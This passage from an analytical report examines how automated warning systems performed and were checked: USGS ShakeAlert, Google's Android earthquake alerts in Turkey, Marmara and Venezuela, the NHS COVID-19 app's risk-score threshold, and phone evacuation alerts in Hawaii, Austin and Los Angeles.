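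MyShake had alarmed users unnecessarily before. In October 2023 it sounded a drill at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19 a.m. because of a time zone mix-up. The error did not involve ShakeAlert's detection software, but the drill was no less disruptive for anyone it woke.

### Questions from Congress and what USGS changed

Six days after the false alert, five Democratic members of Congress from California asked USGS why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards checked unusual readings, how USGS was working with state and local officials to assess the effects, and what criteria determined whether an alert went out (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the error drew attention to the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Department of the Interior, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was "purely technical".

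USGS's public explanation, published on 13 January 2026, answers the first question well but the second only in general terms. It does not address the effects on local officials, although USGS may have replied to the members privately. It also does not settle the argument about the cuts, because a faulty power supply can result from either neglect or bad luck. Station faults are routine. Cal OES reports that about 30% of California's stations need some maintenance each month, from updating software to replacing a severed cable. The software therefore has to handle bad data however well the agencies fund repairs.

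The only completed change that USGS or its partners have described was temporarily disconnecting some Nevada stations while they investigated. In January, USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers, and it does not appear to have announced since then that they are finished. In March 2026, its automated detection system posted several more nonexistent earthquakes in northern California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. No phones sounded, and all the magnitudes were below the 4.5 minimum.

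A stricter check would have delayed the alert for a real earthquake in the same part of Nevada, a magnitude 5.7 that struck 63 km east of Carson City on 9 December 2024. According to ShakeAlert (2024), the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with the magnitude exactly right and the location 5 km off. At 3.5 km a second, the S-waves needed about 18 seconds to reach Carson City, so an extra two seconds of checking would have used up the whole warning there.

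USGS ran an earlier addition, an algorithm for using GPS data, alongside the live system for over a year before certifying it, according to EarthScope's *GPS stations are now part of the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*. That method suits an algorithm that is useful in every large earthquake, but it is less informative about a safeguard against an error that happened once in six years, since a year could pass without a comparable fault. USGS could learn more by replaying the data from both Carson City events through the new software to see whether it rejects the false earthquake and how much it delays the alert for the real one.

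### Turkey, 6 February 2023

Few countries can afford a network of seismometers like California's. Google uses Android phones instead. Every Android phone contains an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when someone turns the phone sideways. The accelerometer can also detect P-waves if the phone is lying still. When it does, the phone sends a signal and its approximate location to Google's servers, which look for the pattern of an earthquake across many phones (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*).

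In 2023 the system had two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" alerts were for weak or light shaking, with an intensity of 3 or 4, and could not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. "Take Action" alerts were for an intensity of 5 or more. They filled the screen and sounded a loud alarm even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. Google's system detected it but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. A 7.8 earthquake releases over 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. Because its estimate was so low, the software forecast dangerous shaking only in a small area and sent 469 Take Action alerts. About ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning.

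Because of a numerical error, another half a million people got only the quieter Be Aware alert. Many were asleep at that hour, and the alert would not have sounded on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. Even if all half a million were among the ten million people in the most danger, about 95% of that group received no alert.

A second large earthquake struck later that day. The system underestimated that one too and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. Over 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes.

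### Why the estimate was so low

The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* summarises Google's three reasons for the failure. The software examined too short a period of data, so it missed the full strength of the earthquake. It included too many phones with unreliable readings. The first, weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which further disrupted the software's measurements of ground movement.

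That last fault undermines an otherwise sensible design, which sends a mild alert early and upgrades it as the estimate grows, to combine speed with accuracy. Because the phones are also the sensors, the first alert can corrupt the data needed for the upgrade, and so can people picking up their phones to read it. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason Google underestimated an aftershock two minutes after the Marmara earthquake and sent no alert.

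Google told the BBC that every early warning system struggles with large earthquakes, and ShakeAlert's record supports this. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, ShakeAlert's first estimate, made after 15 seconds, was magnitude 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026), a USGS paper. But that error of 1.4 was much smaller than Google's error of about 3, and it occurred at sea, far from most of the sensors, rather than in a populated region full of phones.

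### The rerun and the two-year wait

Google's researchers revised the software and ran it on the data from the first earthquake. This time it generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The result shows that the phones had recorded enough information for a much better warning. It is weaker evidence that the software would do as well in the next earthquake, because the researchers revised it knowing what had gone wrong in this one.

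It also does not show how many people would have survived. People towards the edge of the danger area would have had 35 seconds of warning, and those near the fault much less. Many victims were in buildings that collapsed. Thirty-five seconds may be enough to get out of a ground-floor flat, but probably not to wake up and leave the sixth floor, and lying under a table offers limited protection when the whole building collapses.

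In 2023 Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well". BBC reporters had originally set out to show how effective the technology was, but after months of looking they had found nobody in the disaster zone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. Google's researchers disclosed the failure in a paper in *Science* in July 2025, 29 months after the earthquake. By comparison, USGS took 40 days to explain an alert that had wrongly led people to take cover under their desks.

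Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was "really frustrated" by the 29-month delay. During that time, governments deciding whether to pay for their own sensors did not know that Google's system had failed in the largest earthquake it had faced.

### The system's wider record

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) also reports that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and delivered alerts in 98 countries. Stogaitis, a Google engineer, puts the total by July 2025 at over 18,000 earthquakes detected, with 790 million alerts sent for about 2,000 of them. He estimates that the number of people worldwide with access to early warning grew from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of Android.

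The median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. This is an improvement for ordinary earthquakes, but the median is almost no guide to accuracy on the rare giant ones. If the estimates were off by 3 for the largest 1% of earthquakes and by 0.25 for the rest, the median error would still be 0.25.

User feedback is also very favourable. Over 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts, and 85% called them "very helpful". So did 79% of those who had felt no shaking, which suggests that needless alerts annoy people less than one might fear. The most common response to a Take Action alert was to drop, cover and hold on, as the alert advises. But the results cover only people who received an alert and chose to answer. Nearly all of the ten million people in Turkey who should have received a Take Action alert did not get one, so they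 could not rate it.

### A better test, with an awkward result

The 2025 Marmara earthquake, a fairly large one near a major city, tested the revised software. Mousavi and colleagues, almost all of them Google employees, report a probability of detection of 90% and a false alarm ratio of 1%, which is far better than is usual for tornado warnings.

The Be Aware alert covered places with about 36 million residents before the shaking reached them, with a median warning of 56 seconds. That total includes people without a working, connected Android phone, so fewer people got a message. Google sent alerts to over 16 million phones.

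The Take Action alert failed again. About 8 million people experienced shaking of intensity 5 or more, but only about 1% of them could have received the alert, and it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking had reached that level. Mousavi and colleagues explain that the live magnitude estimate stopped at 6.04 instead of reaching 6.2, which made the forecast danger area too small. Most of that area was sea because the epicentre was offshore. The 0.16 error that led to this failure was smaller than the system's median error.

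Most of those people had already received a Be Aware alert, and the earthquake struck at 12:49, when few would have been asleep. The result would have been much worse at 04:17. People in Istanbul, 75 km from the epicentre, got the Be Aware alert about five seconds before the shaking.

Users' reports are less favourable than the 90% figure. Of the 67,056 people who answered the survey, 50.5% said the alert came before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% afterwards. Within 50 km of the epicentre, most said it came during or after. The respondents were not a representative sample, and some may have misremembered the order of events in a frightening few seconds. Still, 92% rated the alert as somewhat or extremely useful, which means that many people must value even a late one, perhaps because it tells them what has just happened.

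At least 359 people were injured in Istanbul, mostly because of panic rather than building damage. The study does not show whether alerts reduced the panic or made it worse. This matters for the cost-loss rule because an alert that makes people run down the stairs or jump from a balcony does much more harm than one that makes them crouch.

### Venezuela, 24 June 2026

Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system. On 24 June 2026 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck the north of the country, and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about 39 seconds later. Phones picked up the first P-waves within three seconds, and Google's first warnings went out six seconds after that. Google's system treated the overlapping waves as a single large event.

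According to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026), Google says its alerts reached 11.4 million people, some of them up to two minutes before the shaking. By Google's count, nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were Take Action alerts, which is about 3,000 times as many as in the first Turkish earthquake. It is unclear whether the 11.4 million refers to people or alerts, because Simon's *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (2026) gives it as the number of alerts, and one person can receive several.

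Individual accounts confirm that some warnings came before the shaking. Jose Flores was driving his family to the cinema in Caracas when his wife's phone sounded, six seconds before the ground began to move. Other users posted screenshots showing an estimated magnitude of 6.2 about 212 miles away, according to The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026). That estimate was at least one unit too low, although the system may have raised it after the screenshots were taken.

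More than 2,000 people died. Simon, writing for Harvard, suggests the alerts may have saved several hundred, but gives no method for the estimate. Her article is an interview with Mostafa Mousavi, who helped create the system and is the lead author of the Marmara study. The Next Web says it is too soon to know whether the alerts saved anyone.

In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi describes videos on social media as "some of the most robust evidence that the system worked as expected". In some of them, a phone sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking starts. The videos are good evidence that some alerts arrived in time, but they cannot show how often this happened, because people who got no alert had nothing to film and people who died could not post. Showing that would require the share of people in severe shaking who received a Take Action alert before it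 began. That share was close to zero in Marmara, despite the 90% headline, and nobody outside Google seems to have calculated it for Venezuela.

The videos also show people rushing outside, although the instruction in the Take Action alert is to drop and cover. Leaving may be the better choice for someone near the door of a building likely to collapse, but in a sound building it means running past falling glass and masonry. People in both kinds of building get the same text because the software forecasts the shaking and has no information about the building.

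### Who should check a private warning system

Google describes its system as a supplement to national ones, but many of its users live in countries that don't have one. Only seven countries have government-run systems that can issue such alerts, according to Simon. The feature is on by default in most Android phones, as Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) notes, so many people depend on it without having chosen to. A government that relies too much on Google's system could do more damage than any one user who does. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked the BBC whether some places would decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to".

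Google has to do part of the checking because it has the best data and the engineers who understand them, but it also has an obvious interest in a favorable result. In Turkey, the first effective check came from journalists who went door to door, which is an unreliable way to find a fault in a system covering 2.5 billion people.

National seismological agencies are well placed to evaluate Google's earthquake alerts because they have their own records of when each earthquake started, how large it was and how strongly each district shook. But they lack Google's record of which alerts went where and when. A useful rule would require Google to give them that record within a few weeks of any earthquake above, say, magnitude 6. It would include every magnitude estimate and the number of alerts of each type sent to each district. Counts by district would not reveal anyone's location. The agency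 could then publish the probability of detection for each type of alert, counting late alerts as misses.

ShakeAlert already publishes something similar for its own messages. Its summary of the false Nevada alert was ready five minutes after the alert went out. It listed the magnitude, the five stations and the forecast for each city, so outsiders had specific details to question. USGS is also a public agency, so members of Congress could demand answers from it. Venezuelan legislators have much less power over a company in California, unless their government makes disclosure a condition of relying on the company's alerts.

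The Marmara study shows that Google can produce most of this information. It includes the successive estimates, the areas alerted and an admission that the top-level alert came too late. But the study appeared 15 months after the earthquake, and Google chose which earthquake to study. When Google disclosed the Turkish failure in 2025, it had released no data on that year's earthquake in Myanmar, according to The Decoder, and had not answered the BBC's question about how the system performed there.

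## The NHS COVID-19 app and its automatic instruction to self-isolate

From September 2020 until 2023, people in England and Wales could install a phone app that told them to stay at home if they had been close to someone with COVID-19. No official reviewed the case first. Unlike an earthquake alert, the message could have waited for an official to review it, since it usually arrived within four hours (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*). The obstacle to this was the number of messages. At the peak in July 2021, the app and the human contact tracers working alongside it sent over 1.5 million notifications and requests to quarantine in a week.

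Human tracers reached fewer contacts per case when infections surged, but the app could handle any number. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) reports that in late 2020 the app notified 4.4 contacts for each infected user who agreed to have contacts notified, compared with 1.8 for manual tracing. The app could also reach strangers whom the infected person could not have named, such as passengers on the same bus.

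A mistaken instruction to isolate is far more disruptive than an unnecessary instruction to take cover under a table, because it can make someone miss days of work. A correct instruction mostly benefits the people the user would otherwise have infected, so a threshold that makes sense for the country can seem unreasonable to the person who has to stay at home.

### Turning Bluetooth signals into a score

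Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. If a user tested positive and agreed to share their codes, every phone that had been nearby calculated a score for the contact. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app split each contact into windows of up to 30 minutes and multiplied three numbers for each window.

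- **Distance:** the weight is 1 within a metre and 1/d² beyond that, where d is the distance in metres. At 2 metres it is 0.25.
- **Duration:** the number of minutes in the window.
- **Infectiousness:** the weight is 2.5 from two days before the infected person's symptoms began to three days after, 1 from the fourth day to the ninth, and zero at other times, according to Fraser, Kendall and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiology of the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app*. For people without symptoms, the date of the positive test takes the place of the first symptoms.

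Ferretti and colleagues scale the result so that 15 minutes at 2 metres with an infectiousness of 1 gives a score of 1. This means dividing by 3.75:

score = distance weight × minutes × infectiousness / 3.75

A window can score at most 20. During the study period, April 2021 to February 2022, the app instructed users to self-isolate if any single window scored above 1.11. The contacts below are invented, but the weights and threshold are as published.

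| Contact with the infected person | Distance weight | Minutes | Infectiousness | Score | Told to isolate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at 2 m, five days after symptoms began | 0.25 | 15 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| 7 minutes at 2 m, on the day symptoms began | 0.25 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.17 | Yes |
| 30 minutes at 4 m, on the day symptoms began | 0.0625 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 8 hours at 5 m, on the day symptoms began | 0.04 | 30 per window | 2.5 | 0.80 per window | No |

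The public rule for a high-risk contact was 15 minutes within 2 metres. The app required slightly more exposure than that late in the infected person's illness and much less at its start, when under two minutes within a metre would in theory have been enough. The NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020) reports that phones sampled the signal only once every 3.6 minutes on average, so they could hardly measure a two-minute contact.

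Because each window is scored separately, a colleague who sits across the office all day gets no message despite a total score of 12.8 (last row), while someone who chats for seven minutes does. The NHS document describes a different method, in which the app adds up the scores for a whole day. Under that method, the colleague would have had to isolate. Either the method changed after October 2020 or the public description was wrong.

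Distance was the hardest part to measure. Bluetooth signals bounce off surfaces such as the metal fittings of a train, so two still phones can appear to be 2 metres apart, then 10, then 3, then 8 (BBC, *NHS Covid-19 app to issue more self-isolate alerts*). An update in October 2020 corrected for such jumps. The team tested the app with groups of up to 20 people in settings that included a pub, a bus, an office and an outdoor barbecue. The updated app scored a high-risk encounter above a medium-risk one about 84% of the time, according to *NHS COVID-19 app* (Briers, 2021), a set of slides by the app's lead scientist. It generally did better outdoors than indoors, where poor ventilation makes contacts more dangerous.

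The formula also included two more weights, one for the user's own susceptibility, such as whether they had been vaccinated, and one for context, such as whether the meeting was indoors. In March 2021 both were still set to 1, so they had no effect, although a human tracer could have asked about these things.

### Five weeks with the wrong threshold

The developers added infectiousness to the score when the app launched nationally on 24 September 2020. This changed the scale, so they planned to lower the threshold from 900 to 180 at the same time, but it stayed at 900 until an update on 29 October. (These figures use an older scale than the 1.11 above.) For those five weeks, a contact needed a score five times as high as intended to trigger an instruction. If the score rose in proportion to time, someone who should have been told to self-isolate after 15 minutes of contact would have been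 told only after 75 minutes.

The NHS admitted this on the day of the update, far into a blog post called *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge global technology* (2020), which says that the threshold "was due to be lowered, but this change did not take place". The government's press release that day, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*, explained the lower threshold as a response to rising infections and did not mention the mistake.

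Newspapers reported it as an error the following week. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate*, citing The Times, reported that thousands of users who should have received a warning did not get one. A government source called the number of warnings "shockingly low", and Android users were among those more likely to have been missed. The blog post does not explain how the team found the error, and Kendall and colleagues say only that the settings changed "after review".

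There is no exact count of the people left without an instruction, but the update gives an idea of the scale. After it, each positive test led to 2.9 times as many notifications. Not all of that increase came from correcting the mistake, because the update also improved the distance estimates and set the new threshold at 120 instead of the planned 180.

During the same weeks, while people at high risk were getting no messages, many users complained about alarming messages they got when their risk was low. Google's and Apple's software showed a "possible exposure" message whenever the app checked a contact, even if the app then rated the contact as low-risk. From 13 October the NHS sent a second message telling these people that they didn't need to do anything, and the October update removed the first message.

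The team could have tested for the error before launch, without data from the public, by leaving two phones 2 metres apart for half an hour, entering a positive test on one, and checking whether the other produced an instruction to self-isolate. This would probably have exposed the error, provided the test used the same settings as the public version.

### The summer of 2021

In spring 2021, pubs and other venues had to start collecting visitors' details, and the app offered a quick way to check in. Active users rose to 18 million by early July, as the Delta variant was spreading and restrictions were ending. Notifications rose to record levels, which newspapers called the "pingdemic". As many as 1.7 million people were thought to be in quarantine, according to The Week's *Thousands told to self-isolate in Covid app pinging error, claims Whitehall whistleblower*.

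The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell by almost a quarter, from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the notifications and the bad press may have caused the fall, but they had no data on why people stopped using the app. Christophe Fraser, the Oxford epidemiologist who led the app's scientific advisers, publicly asked people to keep it, and warned in The Mirror's *Scientist behind NHS Covid app begs people not to delete it* that deleting it could lead to more infections. Deleting a contact tracing app also prevents it from warning the people the user meets, whereas ignoring a tornado siren out of warning fatigue mainly endangers a person's own household.

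The app's threshold did not change that summer, and the number of notifications broadly followed the number of users who tested positive. Critics said the app was too sensitive, but more infections will produce more messages at any fixed threshold.

High infection rates also made the app look less accurate than it was. In May 2021, the odds of testing positive were 77 times as high for recently notified users as for other users, but at the lowest point in the year they were only 2.4 times as high. Kendall and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the rise in infections among everybody else. As a hypothetical example, a risky contact might add 3 percentage points to a person's chance of infection. If the chance without that contact is 0.05%, notified people are 61 times as likely as others to have the virus. If it is 1.5%, they are only three times as likely, even though the contact adds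 the same risk.

The critics still had a reasonable argument for a higher threshold. Kendall and colleagues use a death rate of 1.9% of cases for the Alpha wave of the previous winter and 0.2% for the Delta wave. Preventing an infection in July therefore avoided about a tenth as many deaths as in the winter, but a week at home cost a waiter just as much. Deaths are not the only harm, and one infection can lead to many more. But the cost-loss rule favours a higher threshold when the avoidable loss falls by that much and the cost of isolating doesn't.

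Ministers changed how far back the app looked but kept the threshold the same. When a user without symptoms tested positive, the app had checked their contacts over the previous five days. From 2 August it checked only the previous two, according to the press release *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*. If such a user tested positive on a Friday, the app would no longer notify the people they had dinner with on Monday.

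The government said that as many high-risk contacts would get the instruction as before. That is true only if contacts three to five days before the test carried little risk. This is hard to know for people who test positive without symptoms, because they have no symptoms to indicate when they became infectious. Two weeks later, a Whitehall whistleblower claimed that thousands of people had been told to isolate in error. The Week reports that the health department did not challenge the account and replied that the recent change would mean fewer low-risk contacts having to isolate.

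On 16 August, England exempted fully vaccinated contacts from isolation and advised them to take a test instead. This blanket exemption was a cruder way to account for vaccination than the unused vaccination weight in the risk score.

### Checking the score against seven million contacts

Ferretti and colleagues tested whether the app's risk score predicted infection. Of 7 million contacts notified between April 2021 and February 2022, about 240,000 (3.4%) reported a positive test through the app within 14 days of the exposure. The true share infected was certainly higher, since many people never took a test or never entered the result.

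Some of the 240,000 caught the virus elsewhere. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each person's background risk from the infection rate among other app users in the area, then estimated how much each 30-minute window added to it. The added risk was almost exactly proportional to the window's score, at about 0.3 percentage points per unit.

An agency could have converted the score to a probability by multiplying it by a single factor. The factor would need regular updating because it depends on the variant, vaccination and how many people report their tests.

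The duration of contact mattered more than the app's rule allowed for. At first, the chance of a reported infection rose by 1.1 percentage points for each hour of contact. It then rose more slowly, but was still rising after several days. The median contact lasted about 40 minutes. Among contacts that led to an infection, the median was six hours, and 82% lasted over an hour.

Ferretti and colleagues conclude that contact tracing would have kept over 80% of its effect if it had covered only contacts longer than an hour. More than half of the contacts were shorter, so this rule would have spared over half of the people who had to isolate. The drawback is that short contacts include the strangers whom only the app can reach, while long contacts are often with family and colleagues, who tend to hear about the infection anyway.

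By ignoring the total, the app missed contacts like the office colleague in the table. At 0.3 percentage points per unit, a total of 12.8 implies a risk of nearly 4%, about 11 times that of the seven-minute chat. This assumes the same rate holds for windows below the threshold, which cannot be checked because the app never sent them in. However, adding up duration or scores only slightly improved the overall ranking of contacts. Even a near-optimal method, which used duration and the local infection rate, ranked an infected contact above an uninfected one just 73% of the time.

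Contacts with the same risk score can happen in very different situations, because the app recorded distance and duration but not the social setting. Contacts scored as low-risk were more likely to lead to infection at weekends than on weekdays, perhaps because people were seeing friends indoors without masks.

Risk rises steadily with the score and does not jump at 2 metres or 15 minutes, which is evidence against a natural threshold. Where to set one therefore depends on how the harms of isolation are weighed against those of infection. A single threshold also gives everyone above it the same instruction. People who spent at least eight hours in a day with the infected person, mostly members of the same household, made up 6% of contacts but 41% of infections. People who had contact on only one day made up about 80% of contacts and 35% of infections. Per contact, the first group was roughly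 16 times as likely to catch the virus, yet the app told both groups to stay at home.

Ferretti and colleagues suggest a milder "amber" message that would ask contacts of intermediate length to take a test instead of isolating. In their illustrative model, the amber message cut the social and economic cost by 30–50% with a similar effect on the epidemic. HeatRisk already matches its advice to the level of danger in this way.

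### The infections that no threshold could catch

The study could not estimate the probability of detection because it included only people who had already been notified. Other figures suggest that the app missed most risky contacts for reasons unrelated to the score. In July 2021, users entered about half of all reported tests in the app. Kendall and colleagues estimate that 40–55% of users who tested positive agreed to notify their contacts. At most 29% of people over 16 had contact tracing switched on. If users had mixed at random with everyone else, the chance that a contact with a reported case could trigger a notification was about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.29, or 7%.

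The true figure was probably higher, because friends and relatives of app users are more likely to have the app. Even so, persuading more people to use the app and share their results could have prevented more missed alerts than any change to the threshold.

### How many infections did it prevent?

In one of two estimates of the app's effect from October to December 2020, Wymant and colleagues started with the 1.7 million notifications and the finding that about 6% of the people who received them went on to report a positive test. They then modelled how many infections those people would have caused if they had not isolated. They estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases, with a range from 108,000 to 450,000, while 1.9 million cases occurred.

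About 102,000 of the 1.7 million people notified (6%) tested positive. The model's estimate of the cases averted by the app is almost three times that number because it includes the whole chain of infections that each of these people might have started.

The estimate also depends on how many people obeyed. In one UK survey, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, although 65% had intended to. Other surveys put adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues assumed a value in between, with quarantine preventing 61% of the infections it could have prevented. If the true figure were half that, the estimate would fall by about half.

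Their other method doesn't require an assumption about how well people obeyed the instruction to self-isolate. They compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar infection rates before the launch but differed in how many residents used the app. Cases were 2.3% lower for each additional percentage point of residents using the app, which implies that it averted 594,000 cases (range 317,000 to 914,000). The model implies a reduction of only 0.8% per point.

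The comparison's estimate may be too high because people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways. The model's estimate may be too low because it leaves out people who kept their distance to avoid a notification. Wymant and colleagues think the true figure is probably between the two.

The correction of the threshold error provides some of the best evidence that the app had an effect. When notifications per case rose 2.9-fold, the estimated effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. A general difference in caution between areas would not explain this rise, though the second lockdown and the spread of the Alpha variant soon afterwards complicate the comparison.

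Kendall and colleagues applied the modelling method to the whole first year and estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. They assumed that a notification led the average user to cut risky contacts by 60% until 17 May 2021 and by 40% after that, as public opinion and policy changed. They could not repeat the comparison of neighbouring areas, because people were travelling more and immunity varied from place to place.

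The government had assumed higher compliance during the controversy. It said in an August press release that the app had averted over 50,000 cases in the first three weeks of July, "assuming 60% compliance". At 40%, the same calculation would give about 33,000.

Fraser and Ferretti helped to design the score and co-wrote all three evaluations. That does not make the results wrong, and the UK Health Security Agency offers the data to other researchers on request. But an independent team has more reason to look for a low estimate of the app's effect, and the uncertainty about how far people obeyed the instruction is large enough to allow one.

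### What privacy rules kept out of sight

The app did not collect names or locations, and its codes changed regularly so that nobody could use them to track a person. These protections probably helped persuade millions of people to install it. They also prevented officials from reviewing individual cases, since they would not have known who was involved or where the contact took place.

The same rules made it hard to check the system as a whole. Kendall (2021) writes in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that her co-authors had "very little data to work with", which she gives as one reason their estimates ranged widely. Google and Apple's system restricted what the app could collect, and both companies and the UK's Information Commissioner approved the design. Until an update in December 2020, daily usage reports also went missing or arrived twice, so the data were worst in the weeks when the threshold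 was wrong.

When a user received a notification, the phone sent a separate anonymous report for each risky window, with nothing to link the reports. To identify which reports came from the same person, Ferretti and colleagues kept only the cases in which just one user with a particular phone model, software version and postcode district had received a notification on a given day. This left 60% of the reports, but did not let them tell whether one person had received several notifications over the months.

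Ferretti and colleagues published their study in December 2023, after the app had closed and too late to help adjust the threshold in the summer of 2021, when the argument about sensitivity peaked. They believe that, with enough preparation, a similar analysis could be ready within weeks of a new pathogen appearing.

Such an analysis would still miss everyone whose score was below the threshold. A health agency could fill that gap by asking a few thousand volunteers to share all their scores and take regular tests. The agency would then find out how many infections the threshold was missing, in time to change it, and other users would give up no privacy.

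## Evacuation alerts that waited for a person in Los Angeles and Valencia

The NHS app told people to stay at home without an official's prior approval. Evacuation alerts usually require somebody to decide that people should leave and somebody to release the message. In Valencia in October 2024 and in Los Angeles in January 2025, many phones received alerts hours after the first signs of danger.

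### Who may send an alert

In the United States, most official phone alerts pass through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA runs. To use it, a county must sign an agreement with FEMA, get state approval for the kinds of alert it may send, and have its staff take an online course. The staff use software that the county buys from a private company to pick a template, fill in the details, select the area and release the message. IPAWS checks that the sender has permission, but nobody at FEMA reviews whether the alert is wise. Phone companies then broadcast the alert to every compatible phone in the area.

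FEMA also runs a closed test system where staff practise sending messages. Agencies mostly decide for themselves whether a second person must approve a real message. A false alert in Hawaii shows why some require this. On 13 January 2018, during a drill, a worker at the state's emergency agency sent an alert about an incoming missile to phones across the state. One person could release a statewide alert alone, and the agency had no correction ready, so it took 38 minutes to send one. The agency then required two people for every alert and test, and prepared a cancellation message in advance.

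Other agencies have made similar mistakes. In 2021 a tornado drill in the Kansas City area put a real tornado warning on people's phones. In 2023 Florida woke residents at 4:45 a.m. with a test it had meant only for television stations. In 2020 a duty officer in Ontario sent a false nuclear alert, and the province took 108 minutes to send a correction, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

A second person can notice when the sender has pressed the wrong button or chosen the wrong template. But if only one person is on duty at 3 a.m., requiring a second delays the alert until somebody answers the phone.

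### Sending without asking anyone

Some agencies can alert the public without consulting anyone. In May 2026, nearly 52,000 people in South Austin, Texas, received a message to shelter in place because of a "dangerous violent person with warrants". Several thought it was spam because it contained a link and did not mention Austin, according to KUT News' *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts*. Days later, over 1,300 people in North Austin got an order to "evacuate immediately", followed about an hour later by a message that a "shelter in place" had ended.

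The police had sent all of these through Warn Central Texas, a regional system that residents sign up for, without asking the city's emergency staff. They did coordinate with those staff before a citywide alert about a shooting spree on 17 May. That alert listed the areas to avoid and where to find updates.

Martin Ritchey, who heads emergency communications for the regional council, told KUT News that delaying a message, or not sending it, "can be even worse than sending a bad message". He is probably right when the alert is about an armed suspect. The main problem with Austin's two bad alerts was poor wording, and a template with required fields for the sender, the place and the instruction would fix much of that without adding a second approver.

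An official with sole authority to send an alert can also withhold it. ProPublica reports that officials in Kerr County sent no IPAWS alerts about the water coming down the Guadalupe River during the central Texas floods of 4 July 2025. Steven Kuhr, a former emergency management director for New York State, described "a certain reluctance" to send emergency messages. Some of his counterparts have lost their jobs after warning of disasters that did not materialize. That risk gives officials a personal reason to wait for more evidence, even when the cost-loss rule favors warning the public.

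### The warning that went to ten million people

Los Angeles County uses two programs from the software company Genasys. EVAC is a map that divides the county into named evacuation zones, and ALERT sends the messages. Los Angeles County (2025) described the procedure in a letter to Congress. Field crews report which zones are in danger, and incident commanders decide whether people there should leave. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management (OEM) sits with the commanders and relays their decision to the emergency operations centre, where colleagues write and release the alert.

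At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, staff in Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley. It went to phones across the county, which has about ten million residents.

The staff had selected the right area. The software failed to save its coordinates to the IPAWS channel, and Genasys believed a network disruption might have been the cause (Insurance Journal, 2025). The message therefore went out with no boundary smaller than the county. The software did not warn the staff that the boundary was missing (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report*, 2025).

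Human approval could not catch this error because the fault came after the last human check, so a second approver would have seen the same correct map. To catch it, the software would have to show what IPAWS had actually received, for example "this message will reach ten million people", and ask for confirmation. Genasys has since added a warning that appears when an alert is about to go countywide. The company could not reproduce the fault, so the cause may remain, but the warning should work whatever the cause, as long as the software can detect that the area is missing.

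The correction depended on staff, who noticed the mistake and cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds, then sent a corrected message about 20 minutes later. This was much faster than the corrections in Hawaii and Ontario, but cancelling an alert only stops it from reaching more phones. Anyone who had already received it still had a message that read, in part, "An EVACUATION WARNING has been issued in your area", as Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reports. The alert caused panic as far from the fire as Long Beach.

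If the message had started with a place name, most of those people could have seen that it was not for them. Garcia's office criticised the wording as vague and recommended adding the time. The county says it has now added the date and time to its templates.

The county also had the state send its alerts from 10 to 30 January while Genasys tested the repairs. County staff still chose the area and helped write each message, but had to confirm everything with a state warning centre before the alert went out. This protected people from the faulty software but added another handover during an emergency.

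Old alerts also kept reappearing on phones for days. Los Angeles County told Congress in April that the likely cause was phone equipment coming back online after power cuts. A month later Garcia's office rejected the theory that downed towers were to blame and pointed to overloaded networks, alerts without unique identifiers and alerts set to last too long. ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* describes emails showing that the county had concerns about the alert system within hours of the first big fire on 7 January, two days before the countywide error.

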